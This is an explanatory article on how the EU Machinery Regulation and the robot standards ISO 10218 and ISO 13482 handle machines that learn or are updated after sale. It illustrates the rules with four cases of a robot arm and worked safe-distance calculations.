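# How European Machinery Safety Law Treats Machines That Learn and Change After Sale

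## How European law approves a machine before it is sold

Machinery safety law in the European Union governs how manufacturers design and build machines, from circular saws to robot arms, and what they must prove before anyone may sell or use one. The present rules are in a 2006 directive, which *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will replace on 20 January 2027. Conformity assessment is the legal term for showing that a machine meets the safety requirements. The manufacturer must complete it before first supplying the machine on the European market or, if nobody sells it, before its first use. A company that builds a robot installation for its own factory counts as a manufacturer and has the same duties.

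Assessing a machine before it is sold works well for a saw but less well for a machine that learns, because the machine may later behave in ways that the manufacturer did not assess, around the people who work beside it.

For most machines, the manufacturer does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and takes legal responsibility for it. No authority or outside expert looks at the design before sale. The European Union gives its reason in the regulation's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain why a law was made: the manufacturer knows the design and production process best.

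### From risk assessment to CE marking

European law defines machinery as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a drive system and is assembled for a specific application. A robot arm with a gripper, a controller and a specific task fits this definition. An arm sold without a gripper or a task is normally "partly completed machinery", which follows a separate procedure and gets no CE marking of its own.

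The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment. It defines the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies the hazards within those limits, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decides whether the risk needs reducing. European Union law requires the manufacturer first to design the hazard out or make it smaller, then to add protective measures such as fences or sensors, and only then to warn users about the remaining risks. For a mechanical arm that could strike someone, this might mean lowering its speed, then adding a device that stops it when a person comes close, then training staff. The manufacturer repeats these steps because a new guard can create a new hazard. According to the recitals, the assessment should also cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale.

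The risk assessment determines which of the essential health and safety requirements apply. These are the binding design requirements in Annex III to the regulation, and most of them state a result but let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. For example, protective devices must keep people from reaching moving parts while the parts are moving, and if a component of the device fails, the parts must stop or be unable to start. This requirement does not specify which sensor to use or how far from the moving parts to place it. Where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective in the annex, the design must come as close to it as possible.

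Harmonised standards supply the missing detail. European standardisation organisations draft them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers, but no others. The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that uses a different technical solution must show in its own documents that the solution meets the requirements. If the standardisation organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not fit the request, the Commission may, under further conditions, write "common specifications" itself, which have the same legal effect.

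*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the presumption of conformity to machinery artificial intelligence (AI) systems classed as "high-risk" under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, if they follow standards or common specifications adopted under that Act. The extension lasts until equivalent machinery standards or specifications exist.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can investigate a machine that they suspect of being dangerous, even if it is presumed to comply with the law, and order the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it. They must act even against a machine that meets every requirement if it turns out to present a risk.

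All of this evidence goes into the technical file, which contains the risk assessment, the drawings, the standards the manufacturer applied and the test results. For software that performs safety tasks, the file also includes the source code or programming logic, which national authorities can demand to see if they need it to check compliance. Where sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, limitations and data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated the system. The manufacturer keeps the file for at least ten years.

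After completing these steps, and not before, the manufacturer signs the EU declaration of conformity, which states that it has demonstrated compliance, and fixes the CE marking to the machine. The marking shows that the manufacturer claims conformity. It indicates outside testing only if the four-digit number of a notified body follows it.

### Who does the checking

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessment. It may not design, make, sell, maintain or advise on the machines it assesses, and its assessors' pay may not depend on the number of assessments they complete or on their results. The Commission and the other member states have between two weeks and two months to object before the body starts work. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees.

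Article 25 of the regulation sets out four routes for conformity assessment, built from standard "modules". Three of these routes involve a notified body.

| Route | What happens before sale | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Module A, internal production control | The manufacturer assesses the machine alone | The manufacturer keeps production in line with the technical file |
| Modules B and C, type examination and conformity to type | A notified body examines the technical file and a specimen; the manufacturer then builds to that type | The body reviews the certificate, at the latest before it expires |
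| Module G, unit verification | A notified body tests the individual machine | The module sets no later review |
| Module H, full quality assurance | A notified body audits the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing | The body repeats the audits and may visit unexpectedly |

The choice of procedure depends on Annex I, a list of products with a serious inherent risk. Under Article 25, a machine that is not on the list must go through module A. Part B of the list has nineteen entries, including many woodworking saws, metal presses and protective devices that detect people. Their manufacturers may still use module A, but only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the product and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. Part A has six entries, for which a notified body is compulsory, and the manufacturer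 chooses between modules B and C together, module G, and module H. Part A includes vehicle servicing lifts, as well as safety components and embedded systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A safety function is one that protects people from a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

Industrial robot arms appear in neither part. euRobotics, an association of robotics companies and researchers, noted that under the draft law, too, robot systems as such would still need no certificate, while AI in a safety function would. The Commission's draft proposed removing the manufacturer's own check for all high-risk machines, but the final text keeps that check for Part B.

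The routes differ in how well they handle change, which matters for machines that learn. In type examination (module B), the notified body examines a specimen that represents the planned production. The certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must tell the body about every modification to the approved type that may affect conformity. Each such modification needs further approval, which the body issues as an addition to the certificate. The body must also follow the state of the art and consider whether advances have made the approved type outdated. If it withdraws the certificate, the manufacturer must stop placing further machines of that type on the market. Module B has no equivalent step for machines already in use, so any action on those has to come from the general duties of manufacturers and authorities.

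Unit verification examines the individual machine most closely, because the notified body tests the very unit that the customer will get. Where no standard exists, the body decides which tests are appropriate. But the machine is examined only at one point in time. Full quality assurance (Module H) comes closest to continuing oversight, because the auditors return and the manufacturer must report intended changes to its quality system. However, the auditors inspect the manufacturer's organisation, including its procedures, records, test sites and staff qualifications. Module H does not provide for inspecting a machine that has been running for two years on a customer's premises.

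### Why the 2006 directive had to go

Directive 2006/42/EC, which the regulation replaces, works on the same principles. It was written to be neutral about technology, so it already applies to machines that contain AI, but its omissions were a problem.

The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) described the central difficulty, which is that an assessment before sale works as long as the manufacturer can determine a product's future behaviour in advance, but may otherwise stop matching the product. The Commission suggested that a self-learning product might then need a new assessment, if its own behaviour had changed its intended use and affected its compliance. It said this might happen "in the future", and the report is more a list of possible gaps than a record of accidents. It also lists safety risks from network connections,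 faulty data and systems whose decisions people cannot trace.

A year later, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) drew on an impact assessment and turned these worries into specific criticisms of the directive. Robots had begun to work directly alongside people, and machines had become connected to networks. Software updates could change a machine's behaviour after sale, and manufacturers might be unable to carry out a full risk assessment of a machine-learning application before sale. The directive was also written as if every mobile machine had a driver, either on board or at a remote control.

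There were also more routine reasons for replacing the directive. Member states had interpreted it differently when they wrote it into national law, a step that a regulation does not require. Its list of high-risk machines was fifteen years old, and it had no rule for machines that someone substantially modifies without the manufacturer's agreement. Some market surveillance authorities had asked for a new assessment and CE marking whenever an update that the manufacturer had not foreseen affected safety. The regulation contains a version of this idea, called "substantial modification".

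Machines that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market under the directive before the changeover on 20 January 2027 may stay on sale. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the directive remain valid until they expire.

### How a learned system changes

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It can be written as *y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* is the input, such as a camera image, *θ* represents the parameters, and *y* is the output, such as "person at two metres" or "nobody there". During training, a program runs the model on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the results are good enough. In use, the model computes outputs from new images, which alone does not change the parameters.

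What happens to *θ* after sale separates three situations that the phrase "self-learning machine" tends to blur.

In a frozen model, the parameters *θ* stay as they were on the day of the assessment. Most discussion of learning machines concerns this kind. According to a note to the Commission's 2020 report, which appears in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2020)64* (2020), "self-learning" mostly means that a machine can learn during its training, and it need not continue learning after deployment. A frozen model's surroundings can still change. The Commission gave the example of a system that has difficulty recognising objects in poor light. Such a system can pass its tests in a bright hall and fail in a dim one, even though its parameters are the same.

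When a manufacturer retrains a model, it produces a new set of parameters in its own development process and sends them out as an update. It can test the new version first and send the same version to every machine. The model changes at a known moment and stays the same between updates.

A machine that learns after sale changes its own parameters or rules during use, based on the conditions it operates in. These changes may be small or large, and may continue for years. If two robot arms leave the factory identical but one handles glass bottles and the other steel brackets, their parameters will become different. The specimen that a notified body examined then represents neither arm exactly, and unless the design includes a check, each arm acts on its new parameters before anyone has tested them.

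### One robot arm, four cases

Four versions of an industrial robot arm illustrate the distinctions the law makes. The arm picks parts out of a bin and sets them on a conveyor. It has no fence around it, and workers walk up several times an hour to change the bin, so the arm has to stop before it can hit them.

- Case A: the arm learns on site how best to grasp the parts. A conventional laser scanner, which measures distances with light pulses and runs on fixed software, watches the floor and stops the arm when someone enters a set zone.
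- Case B: a neural network, a common type of machine-learning model, detects people in camera images and triggers the stop. The manufacturer trained it before sale and then froze it.
- Case C: the arm is the one from case B, but a year after the sale the manufacturer sends a retrained detector as an update.
- Case D: the detector adjusts itself on site, for example to the lighting and work clothes of one particular factory.

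In case A, the arm learns how to do its job, and a conventional scanner protects people. If the scanner is a separate product, it belongs to the person-detecting devices in Part B of Annex I, and its maker can assess it without a notified body by following suitable standards. The arm's learning still affects safety because engineers size the scanner's zone by the arm's stopping distance, which increases if the arm teaches itself to move faster or lift heavier parts. The safety of case A therefore depends on whether something else limits the arm's speed and load.

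In the other three cases, the learned model is itself the safety function, and an error can mean that the arm does not stop. Case D is the clearest candidate for Part A and compulsory third-party assessment. Case B is harder to place because the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and a frozen detector no longer evolves in any ordinary sense. In Case C, timing also matters because the law distinguishes updates that the manufacturer planned for at the time of sale from those it did not.

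## What the Machinery Regulation requires of machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation's rules for machines that learn are in three annexes, not in a chapter of their own. Annex III contains safety requirements that limit what a machine may learn, Annex IV lists what the manufacturer must document, and Annex I determines when the manufacturer must bring in a notified body.

Annex III describes learning more broadly than Annex I. It refers to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that is designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. This wording mentions neither machine learning nor safety functions, so it plausibly includes the arm in case A, which only learns how to grasp parts. Annex I leaves the arm out because it requires the self-evolving behaviour to use machine learning and to ensure a safety function. The regulation defines neither "self-evolving"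 nor "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12 refers to machines that do defined tasks in structured surroundings but can learn new actions there, which is a fair description of the arm.

In July 2026 the European Union changed how machinery law relates to the AI Act, but it kept the wording of these annexes. The Commission must still add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III through delegated acts, which are binding rules that amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, and until they do, manufacturers have to work with the 2023 wording.

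### The evolution a manufacturer must assess

Point 1 of the general principles in Annex III requires the risk assessment to include hazards that could arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, if those hazards are foreseeable at the time of sale. The manufacturer therefore has to assess the machine as it leaves the factory and also work out what it is supposed to learn and what could go wrong as it learns.

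In case A, the manufacturer intends the arm to find better grasps. The manufacturer can foresee that the arm might lift a part by its edge and drop it, or take a shorter path that passes closer to the worker at the bin. The arm might also learn to jolt the bin to free a stuck part, which nobody intended. The sentence about intended evolution does not cover that behaviour, but the manufacturer must still consider it under the ordinary duty to identify the hazards that a machine may generate, which applies whether or not the behaviour was intended.

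Point 1 also covers machines that work together as one installation. If the arm learns to work faster than the conveyor can carry parts away, the parts pile up and may fall. The manufacturer of the whole installation must consider this risk even if each machine is safe by itself.

The detector in case B does not change after sale, so the manufacturer assesses it as a fixed function, including the conditions in which it works badly. The recital on foreseen software updates is relevant to the update in case C, but it is not binding. The binding text leads to the same result less directly, because protective measures must aim to eliminate risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime, and the European Union defines "lifetime" to include digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees.

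Case D demands the most from the assessment. The manufacturer wants the detector to adapt to one factory's lighting and work clothes. A foreseeable hazard is that, after months of detecting only people in yellow vests, it becomes worse at recognising a visitor in a dark coat.

### The changes a control system must prevent

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, restricts learning directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. For a camera detector, these might include its maximum range, the minimum light it needs and the time it takes to signal a stop. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that "could lead to hazardous situations", even while the machine is learning.

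The section contains this rule twice, with small differences. The first version has no comma after "settings or rules", so the ban could be read as protecting only settings that the machine or its operators generated. The second version has the comma, and so covers any change that the machine or an operator makes. The second reading is more sensible, since the manufacturer's original settings need the protection most. The second version also requires that such changes "shall be prevented", so the design itself has to block them, and a warning in the manual would not be enough.

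Section 1.2.1 also bars the machine's parameters from changing "in an uncontrolled way" where this could create a hazardous situation. The same rule appears in section 1.2.6, on power failures, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of ordinary settings such as speed or pressure, but the wording also fits the parameters of a learned model.

These requirements do not prohibit learning in general. Section 1.2.3 lets a machine in automatic mode change its operating conditions without human intervention, as long as no hazardous situation results.

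Case A shows how a manufacturer can comply without predicting what the arm will learn. The distance *d* that a person covers while the arm is stopping is *d* = *v* × *t*, where *v* is the person's walking speed and *t* is the time from detection to standstill. If a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the worker covers 0.8 metres, so the scanner's zone must reach at least that far beyond the arm. If the arm learns to swing faster and then takes 0.8 seconds to stop, the worker covers 1.28 metres, and the old zone is too small.

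The manufacturer can rule this out by setting a maximum speed and load, calculating the longest stopping time possible within those limits, and sizing the zone for that time. Something outside the learning program must then enforce the limits. Within them, the arm can learn any grasp, as long as it does not drop or throw the part, which section 1.2.1 also forbids.

In case B the machine does not change itself, so the ban matters only for operators, who must not be able to make the detector less sensitive than is safe. Section 1.2.1 also requires that "errors in the control system logic" must not lead to hazardous situations, which is a bigger problem here. It is unclear whether missing a person counts as such an error, since the software ran as its developers designed it. If it does, a detector that sometimes misses people cannot meet the requirement alone and needs a second protective measure.

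Case C is awkward because the ban names the machine and its operators but not the manufacturer, so an update that the manufacturer sends over a network seems to fall outside it. But the regulation defines an operator as anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains or repairs machinery, among other tasks, so a technician who loads the same update on site may well count as one. It would be strange if the ban applied or not depending on how the update reached the machine. Updates fall mainly under other rules, above all those on substantial modification.

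Case D is the hardest to reconcile with the text, because every adjustment changes the safety function itself. Section 1.4.3 also requires protective devices to be "adjustable only by means of an intentional action". A detector that retunes itself overnight does so without an intentional action, unless switching on the learning function counts as one. Read literally, this requirement rules out case D.

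That reading is probably too strict. Annexes I and II both list self-evolving safety components as products that manufacturers may sell, which would be odd if no such component could lawfully evolve. The sentence is more likely meant to address people changing a device's settings by accident. But the literal reading is still possible. The testing company Intertek (2025) believes that "self-evolving" includes frozen models, and if it does, Annex I would still cover some components.

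### Task, movement space and correction

Section 1.2.1 adds three requirements that apply only to the control systems of self-evolving machines. One concerns records of safety-related decisions, another limits what the machine does, and the third requires that the machine can be corrected.

The control system must not cause the machine to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". In case A, the task is to move parts from the bin to the conveyor, and the movement space is the volume the arm needs to do this. The arm may learn a new grip but may not start sorting parts on the floor or reach into a neighbouring bin. The manufacturer writes the definition and can make it broad to leave more room for learning, but it then has more hazards to assess, because every position and action inside the definition is part of the machine's normal use.

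This works well for an arm, because a controller can measure and limit its position, but it does little for a detector. In case D, the arm can stay inside its permitted space, do exactly its defined task and still hit a worker that the detector missed.

Finally, it must be "possible at all times to correct" the machine so as to maintain its inherent safety. The regulation does not specify who must be able to correct it, or how. Stopping the machine is probably not enough, since other sections already require stop controls and, for most machines, an emergency stop. For case D, an obvious solution is to store the parameters that the notified body examined and let someone restore them on site. "At all times" suggests that correction should be possible even when the network is down or the manufacturer has gone out of business, though no official text confirms this.

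Section 1.1.2 sets a related duty for all machinery. Where applicable, the design must let the user test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment and, where appropriate, descriptions of the test procedures. For a laser scanner, the user may only need to step into the zone and check that the arm stops. The same test is weaker evidence for a self-adjusting detector, because the detector may respond differently to another person or other clothing, and its behaviour may change after the test.

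### Telling people what the machine will do

A machine that has learned a new movement can surprise people who were used to the old one. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, addresses this. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt a self-evolving machine to respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and to communicate its planned actions (such as "what it is going to do ...") to operators in a way they can understand.

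In case A, the arm could project its next path onto the floor or show a light on the side it is about to swing towards. Explaining why it acts is harder. A controller can report that the arm is moving left because the next part is there, but a learned model's choice of one grip over another may come without a comparable explanation.

The requirement is also weaker than those on control systems. It is one of several principles that the manufacturer must take into account when reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it applies only "where relevant". It protects only operators, which probably includes the worker who changes the bin but not a visitor who walks past. The regulation's wider term, "exposed person", covers anybody in the danger zone. In cases B to D, a message about the next movement cannot replace the detector, since the person most at risk may be looking the other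 way.

### Machines that drive themselves

The arm in the four cases is stationary. If the manufacturer mounts it on a self-driving platform that travels between bins, chapter 3 of Annex III also applies. The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which the machine ensures all its essential safety functions in its travel and work area without an operator's permanent involvement.

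Such a machine must move inside an enclosed zone surrounded by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. The instructions must describe its intended travel areas, work areas and danger zones.

Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance and alerts them to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. This supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while able to see its movement and work area, directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. Even when the supervisor gives an order, the control system must perform the safety functions by itself.

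Chapter 3 does not mention learning. It imposes the same duties on a driverless platform with fixed software as on one that improves its own routes, and the limits on learning come from section 1.2.1. Because the chapter restricts the supervisory function to those few commands, a manufacturer cannot send a retrained model through that function and has to provide a separate channel.

### What the technical file contains

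The file's items on safety software are the source code and the description of sensor-driven systems. Both suit a laser scanner better than a neural network. The regulation defines source code as the installed software in a programming language that people can understand. For a neural network, that code may be a few hundred lines describing how the layers connect. The network's response to an image also depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers that no inspector can read as they would read code.

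Annex IV does not list trained parameters or training data as separate items. The closest item is the description of the system, including its "general characteristics". A careful manufacturer could use this item to document where the training images came from, which lighting conditions they covered and how often the detector missed a person in tests. But a manufacturer could also write a page of generalities and argue that it meets the requirement.

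In case D the file has a further weakness, because it can describe the detector as sold and how it adapts, but not the parameters each machine will have a year later. Annex IV requires a manufacturer of series-produced machines to document the internal measures that will keep the machines in conformity, but it does not require a new entry in the file each time a machine changes its own parameters.

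### When a notified body must take part

Two of the six entries in Part A of Annex I, points 5 and 6, concern self-evolving systems. Point 5 covers safety components, which the regulation defines as parts or software placed on the market independently. Point 6 covers machinery with such a system built in, but "in respect only of those systems".

If the manufacturer of the arm in case D develops its own detector, the notified body therefore examines the detection system, and the manufacturer itself assesses the rest of the arm. If the manufacturer buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed as a separate product, the arm needs no further third-party assessment just because it contains the detector. Recital 54 explains this.

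Leaving the arm's speed, load and brakes out of the compulsory examination saves work, but they determine whether a detector that reacts in a fifth of a second is fast enough to be safe. The manufacturer therefore has to consider the detector and the arm together in its own risk assessment.

The arm in case A stays out of Part A because its learning does not ensure a safety function, but the manufacturer could inadvertently change that. The size of the scanner's zone depends on the limits on speed and load, so enforcing those limits is a safety function. If the manufacturer relies on the learning program to respect the limits, the program ensures a safety function and point 6 applies. A fixed limiter in the controller avoids this.

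The result for each case depends on whether a supplier sells the detecting device separately or the arm's manufacturer builds it in:

| Case | Device sold separately | Device built into the arm |
|---|---|---|
| A: fixed scanner, learning arm | Part B; the maker may assess it alone if it follows suitable standards | Not listed; the arm's manufacturer assesses everything alone |
| B: frozen detector | Part A if frozen models count as self-evolving, otherwise Part B | Notified body for the detector if frozen models count, otherwise none |
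| C: detector with a later update | As in case B at first sale | As in case B at first sale |
| D: detector that learns on site | Part A; notified body compulsory | Notified body compulsory for the detector only |

For case B, the uncertainty about "self-evolving" therefore matters most when the detector is built in. A separate frozen detector might fall outside Part A, but it would still be a device for detecting people under Part B, so its maker could do without a notified body only by following harmonised standards. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, these must be updated or supplementary standards. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, noted in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the regulation as of August 2026. For now, the maker of a separate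 learned detector will probably need a notified body under either part. With a built-in detector, the meaning of "self-evolving" determines whether a notified body is required or there is no outside check at all.

Compulsory assessment need not be permanent. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A only if it meets at least one of four conditions. Two of these, recurring accidents and repeated misuse of standards, depend on a record that learned safety functions have hardly had time to build. The other two fit these functions better: a lack of harmonised standards, and "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for new technologies. If standards appear and the methods mature, the Commission can move the two entries to Part B by delegated act, and manufacturers that follow the standards could then assess their own systems.

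### Knowing in advance which changes are dangerous

The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the evolution it intends and can foresee, and section 1.2.1 requires the control system to prevent changes that could lead to hazardous situations. The duty to assess covers only what is foreseeable at the time of sale, while the duty to prevent hazardous changes has no such limit. General principle 2 does restrict the safety requirements to conditions of use that the manufacturer foresaw and to foreseeable abnormal situations, but this concerns how and where people use the machine, not what the machine learns. A manufacturer could therefore assess everything it was able to foresee and still sell a machine that violates section 1.2.1.

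Much depends on how the word "could" is read. The regulation defines "hazard" and "risk", but it does not define a hazardous situation or attach a probability to "could". On the strictest reading, almost any change to a person detector could lead to a hazardous situation, because any new set of parameters might miss someone the old set would have detected. This reading would forbid case D entirely. A more lenient reading would permit changes that the manufacturer has good reason to think harmless, but whether a change is allowed would then depend on how good those reasons are.

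The reasons can be very good for the arm in case A. Speed, load and position have a known relation to stopping distance, so the manufacturer can set limits in advance and have a simple device enforce them. The detector in case D has no comparable limits. Its parameters have no individual meaning that an engineer could inspect, and a small adjustment that helps in one factory's lighting may affect how it detects people it rarely encounters. The manufacturer cannot sort such changes into safe and dangerous ones beforehand, but it can make the machine hold back each new version until that version has passed a fixed set of tests. Whether this counts as prevention depends on how much the tests can detect. The Commission raised this difficulty in its 2021 proposal, but the regulation does not supply a method.

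General principle 3 gives manufacturers some leeway when the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet. The maker of a self-adjusting detector might argue that it has done the best anyone can, because no known method can guarantee that every adjustment is safe.

The argument is weak if a laser scanner or a detector that has stopped learning would protect the same workers, because then the objective is attainable and the manufacturer has chosen a design that misses it. It is stronger where no fixed device can protect them, for instance if the machine has to tell a crouching person from a sack of the same size in changing light. Recital 49 adds that the state of the art is assessed at the time of construction, and that technical and economic requirements also count. The design of a machine that learns for ten years would therefore still be judged by the state of the art when it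 was built.

Official guidance could settle some of these questions, although it would not bind the courts. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for CE marking, reports that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed the first four chapters of the guidance on 5 November 2026. Those chapters explain only two items of section 1.2.1, on outside influences such as cyberattacks and on the logging of software versions. They do not explain the ban on hazardous changes. The chapter on AI in safety functions is still under discussion. Its drafters, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, recorded a "wide variety of positions" on the subject in their *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

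A joint position published at a meeting of the expert group, which IBF Solutions also reported on, requests that the AI provisions apply no sooner than 24 months after the guidance is complete. The European Union has not granted this request, and the provisions apply from 20 January 2027 with the rest of the regulation.

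## What the robot standards ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 require

The Machinery Regulation leaves it to standards to set most numerical limits, such as how fast an arm may move near a person or how often its stop function may fail. Makers of factory robots take these limits from ISO 10218, and makers of robots for homes, shops and care facilities use ISO 13482. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has no authority in European law, so its standards give a presumption of conformity only after CEN, one of the European standardisation organisations, has adopted them and the Commission has cited them in the Official Journal.

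### The robot and the application

ISO 10218 has two parts, both revised in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the industrial robot, meaning the arm and its controller. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the application, which also includes the gripper, the workpieces, the sensors and the surrounding cell. This division roughly matches the legal distinction between partly completed machinery and machinery. The company that turns a bare arm into a working application, usually called an integrator, therefore has the manufacturer's duties for the whole application.

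Most questions about a learning arm fall under Part 2, because the maker of a bare arm cannot know that it will reach into a bin of steel brackets while a worker stands next to it. In case A, the grasping program and the laser scanner are part of the application, as is the detector in the other three cases. Even if the robot maker supplies the learning program, the integrator has to assess what the arm might learn in that workplace.

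### Safety functions and their reliability

The 2011 editions of ISO 10218 had one blanket rule for safety-related control functions: performance level d and category 3. A performance level is a grade from a to e for how reliably a safety function works, with e the strictest. Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the function. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, explains that the 2025 editions largely abandon this rule. Part 2 instead lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each a default level. Umbreit's examples include these four:

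| Safety function | Intended result | Required? | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | Always | c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that the protective devices control cease | Always | d |
| Enabling function | A protective stop | Under certain conditions | d |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second | Always | d |

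Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation. Level c allows up to three per million hours. The emergency stop has the lowest level in the table because a worker presses it when something else has already gone wrong, whereas the protective stop has to work every time someone walks up to the arm.

A designer can depart from a default level after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which means more paperwork. Part 1 adds a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and these usually need only level b. Previously, every industrial robot had to meet the same requirements, regardless of size. For all other robots, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which is written from the industry's side.

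For case A, the list adds a reliability target for the fixed speed limit outside the learning program: level d by default.

In case B, the neural network triggers the protective stop, so the default is performance level d. Part 2 defines the function by its result, so a neural network could in principle perform it. But the failure rate behind a performance level mainly covers faults such as a broken wire or a failed processor. If the network overlooks a crouching worker while every component works, that does not count as a fault, so a manufacturer would have to measure such misses separately.

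### Working without a fence

ISO has now moved the rules for robots that share a workspace with people from a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, into Part 2, which describes three types of collaboration. In hand-guided control, a worker leads the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person, and the arm slows or stops before the two can touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure.

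Force limiting has become much more common in recent years, Umbreit writes, and robots that use it usually need no fence. Part 2 sets limit values for two kinds of contact, one in which a body part such as a hand is clamped and one in which a body part such as an upper arm is pushed but can move away. Force limits usually matter for contact over a large area, such as the side of the robot's arm. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, including those of the workpiece.

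A learning arm can exceed a pressure limit without moving faster or pushing harder. Suppose the arm in case A has no scanner and relies on force limiting. An engineer tests it while it holds a bracket with the flat side outwards, so a push of 100 newtons spreads over 10 square centimetres. Later the arm learns a better grip that leaves a corner facing the worker, and the same push acts on one square centimetre, which makes the pressure ten times as high. Limits on speed and load are therefore enough only if a scanner keeps people away from the moving arm. Where contact is part of the design, the manufacturer also has to restrict which grips the arm may learn, or test the worst one.

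### How an update changes the safe distance

The earlier calculation for case A counted only how far the worker walks while the arm is stopping. Speed and separation monitoring also has to count the arm's own movement towards the worker. The protective separation distance in ISO/TS 15066 is the sum of the person's travel, the robot's travel during the reaction time, its braking distance and some allowances. If both move at constant speed until the arm starts to brake, and the arm then slows down evenly, the distance is

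*S* = *v* × (*T* + *B*) + *u* × *T* + ½ × *u* × *B* + *A*

where *v* is the person's speed, *u* the robot's speed, *T* the reaction time, *B* the braking time and *A* the allowances. The allowances cover how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that moves at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes in 0.4 seconds, and the allowances come to 0.3 metres, so the safe distance is 1.4 metres. In case C, the manufacturer then sends a retrained detector that takes 0.2 seconds longer to report a person, perhaps because it waits for more images to avoid false alarms. At 30 images a second, that delay is only six images.

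| Part of the distance | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.80 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Safe distance | 1.40 m | 1.92 m |

The motors, brakes and camera have not changed, but an arm that still begins to stop at 1.4 metres now stops too late. The shortfall of 0.52 metres is larger than all the allowances combined. If the factory has no room for a larger distance and keeps the same brakes, the arm has to slow to about 0.59 metres per second, roughly 40 per cent slower than before.

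A manufacturer can catch this by timing the new detector before sending it out. The manufacturer could also plan for it at the time of sale by calculating the distance for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and having the controller reject any slower detector. Case D needs this kind of safeguard because nobody times the detector when it adjusts itself overnight.

The time the computer takes to process an image is simple to measure, but the time it takes to detect a person is harder to determine because it can depend on what they are wearing. If the detector picks up a visitor in a dark coat half a second later than a worker in a yellow vest, the safe distance has to allow for the longer delay.

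Umbreit's overview of the 2025 changes mentions cybersecurity, interlocks, lifting and gripper systems, but no rules for learned behaviour. The numerical limits apply to learned and programmed movements alike, which helps with case A. The standards specify what a learned detector has to achieve, but the manufacturer has to find its own way to show that a retrained version still achieves it.

### Robots in homes and care settings

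ISO 13482 deals with robots outside factories. The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three types of "personal care robot". Mobile servant robots fetch and carry things, physical assistant robots support a person's movements, and person carrier robots transport people. The standard does not cover toys or medical robots.

ISO 13482 has a clause on hazards due to "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". A servant robot would make such a decision if it mistook a full pan of soup for an empty one and spilled it on someone. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists this hazard alongside more ordinary ones, such as battery charging, robot motion and people not noticing the robot.

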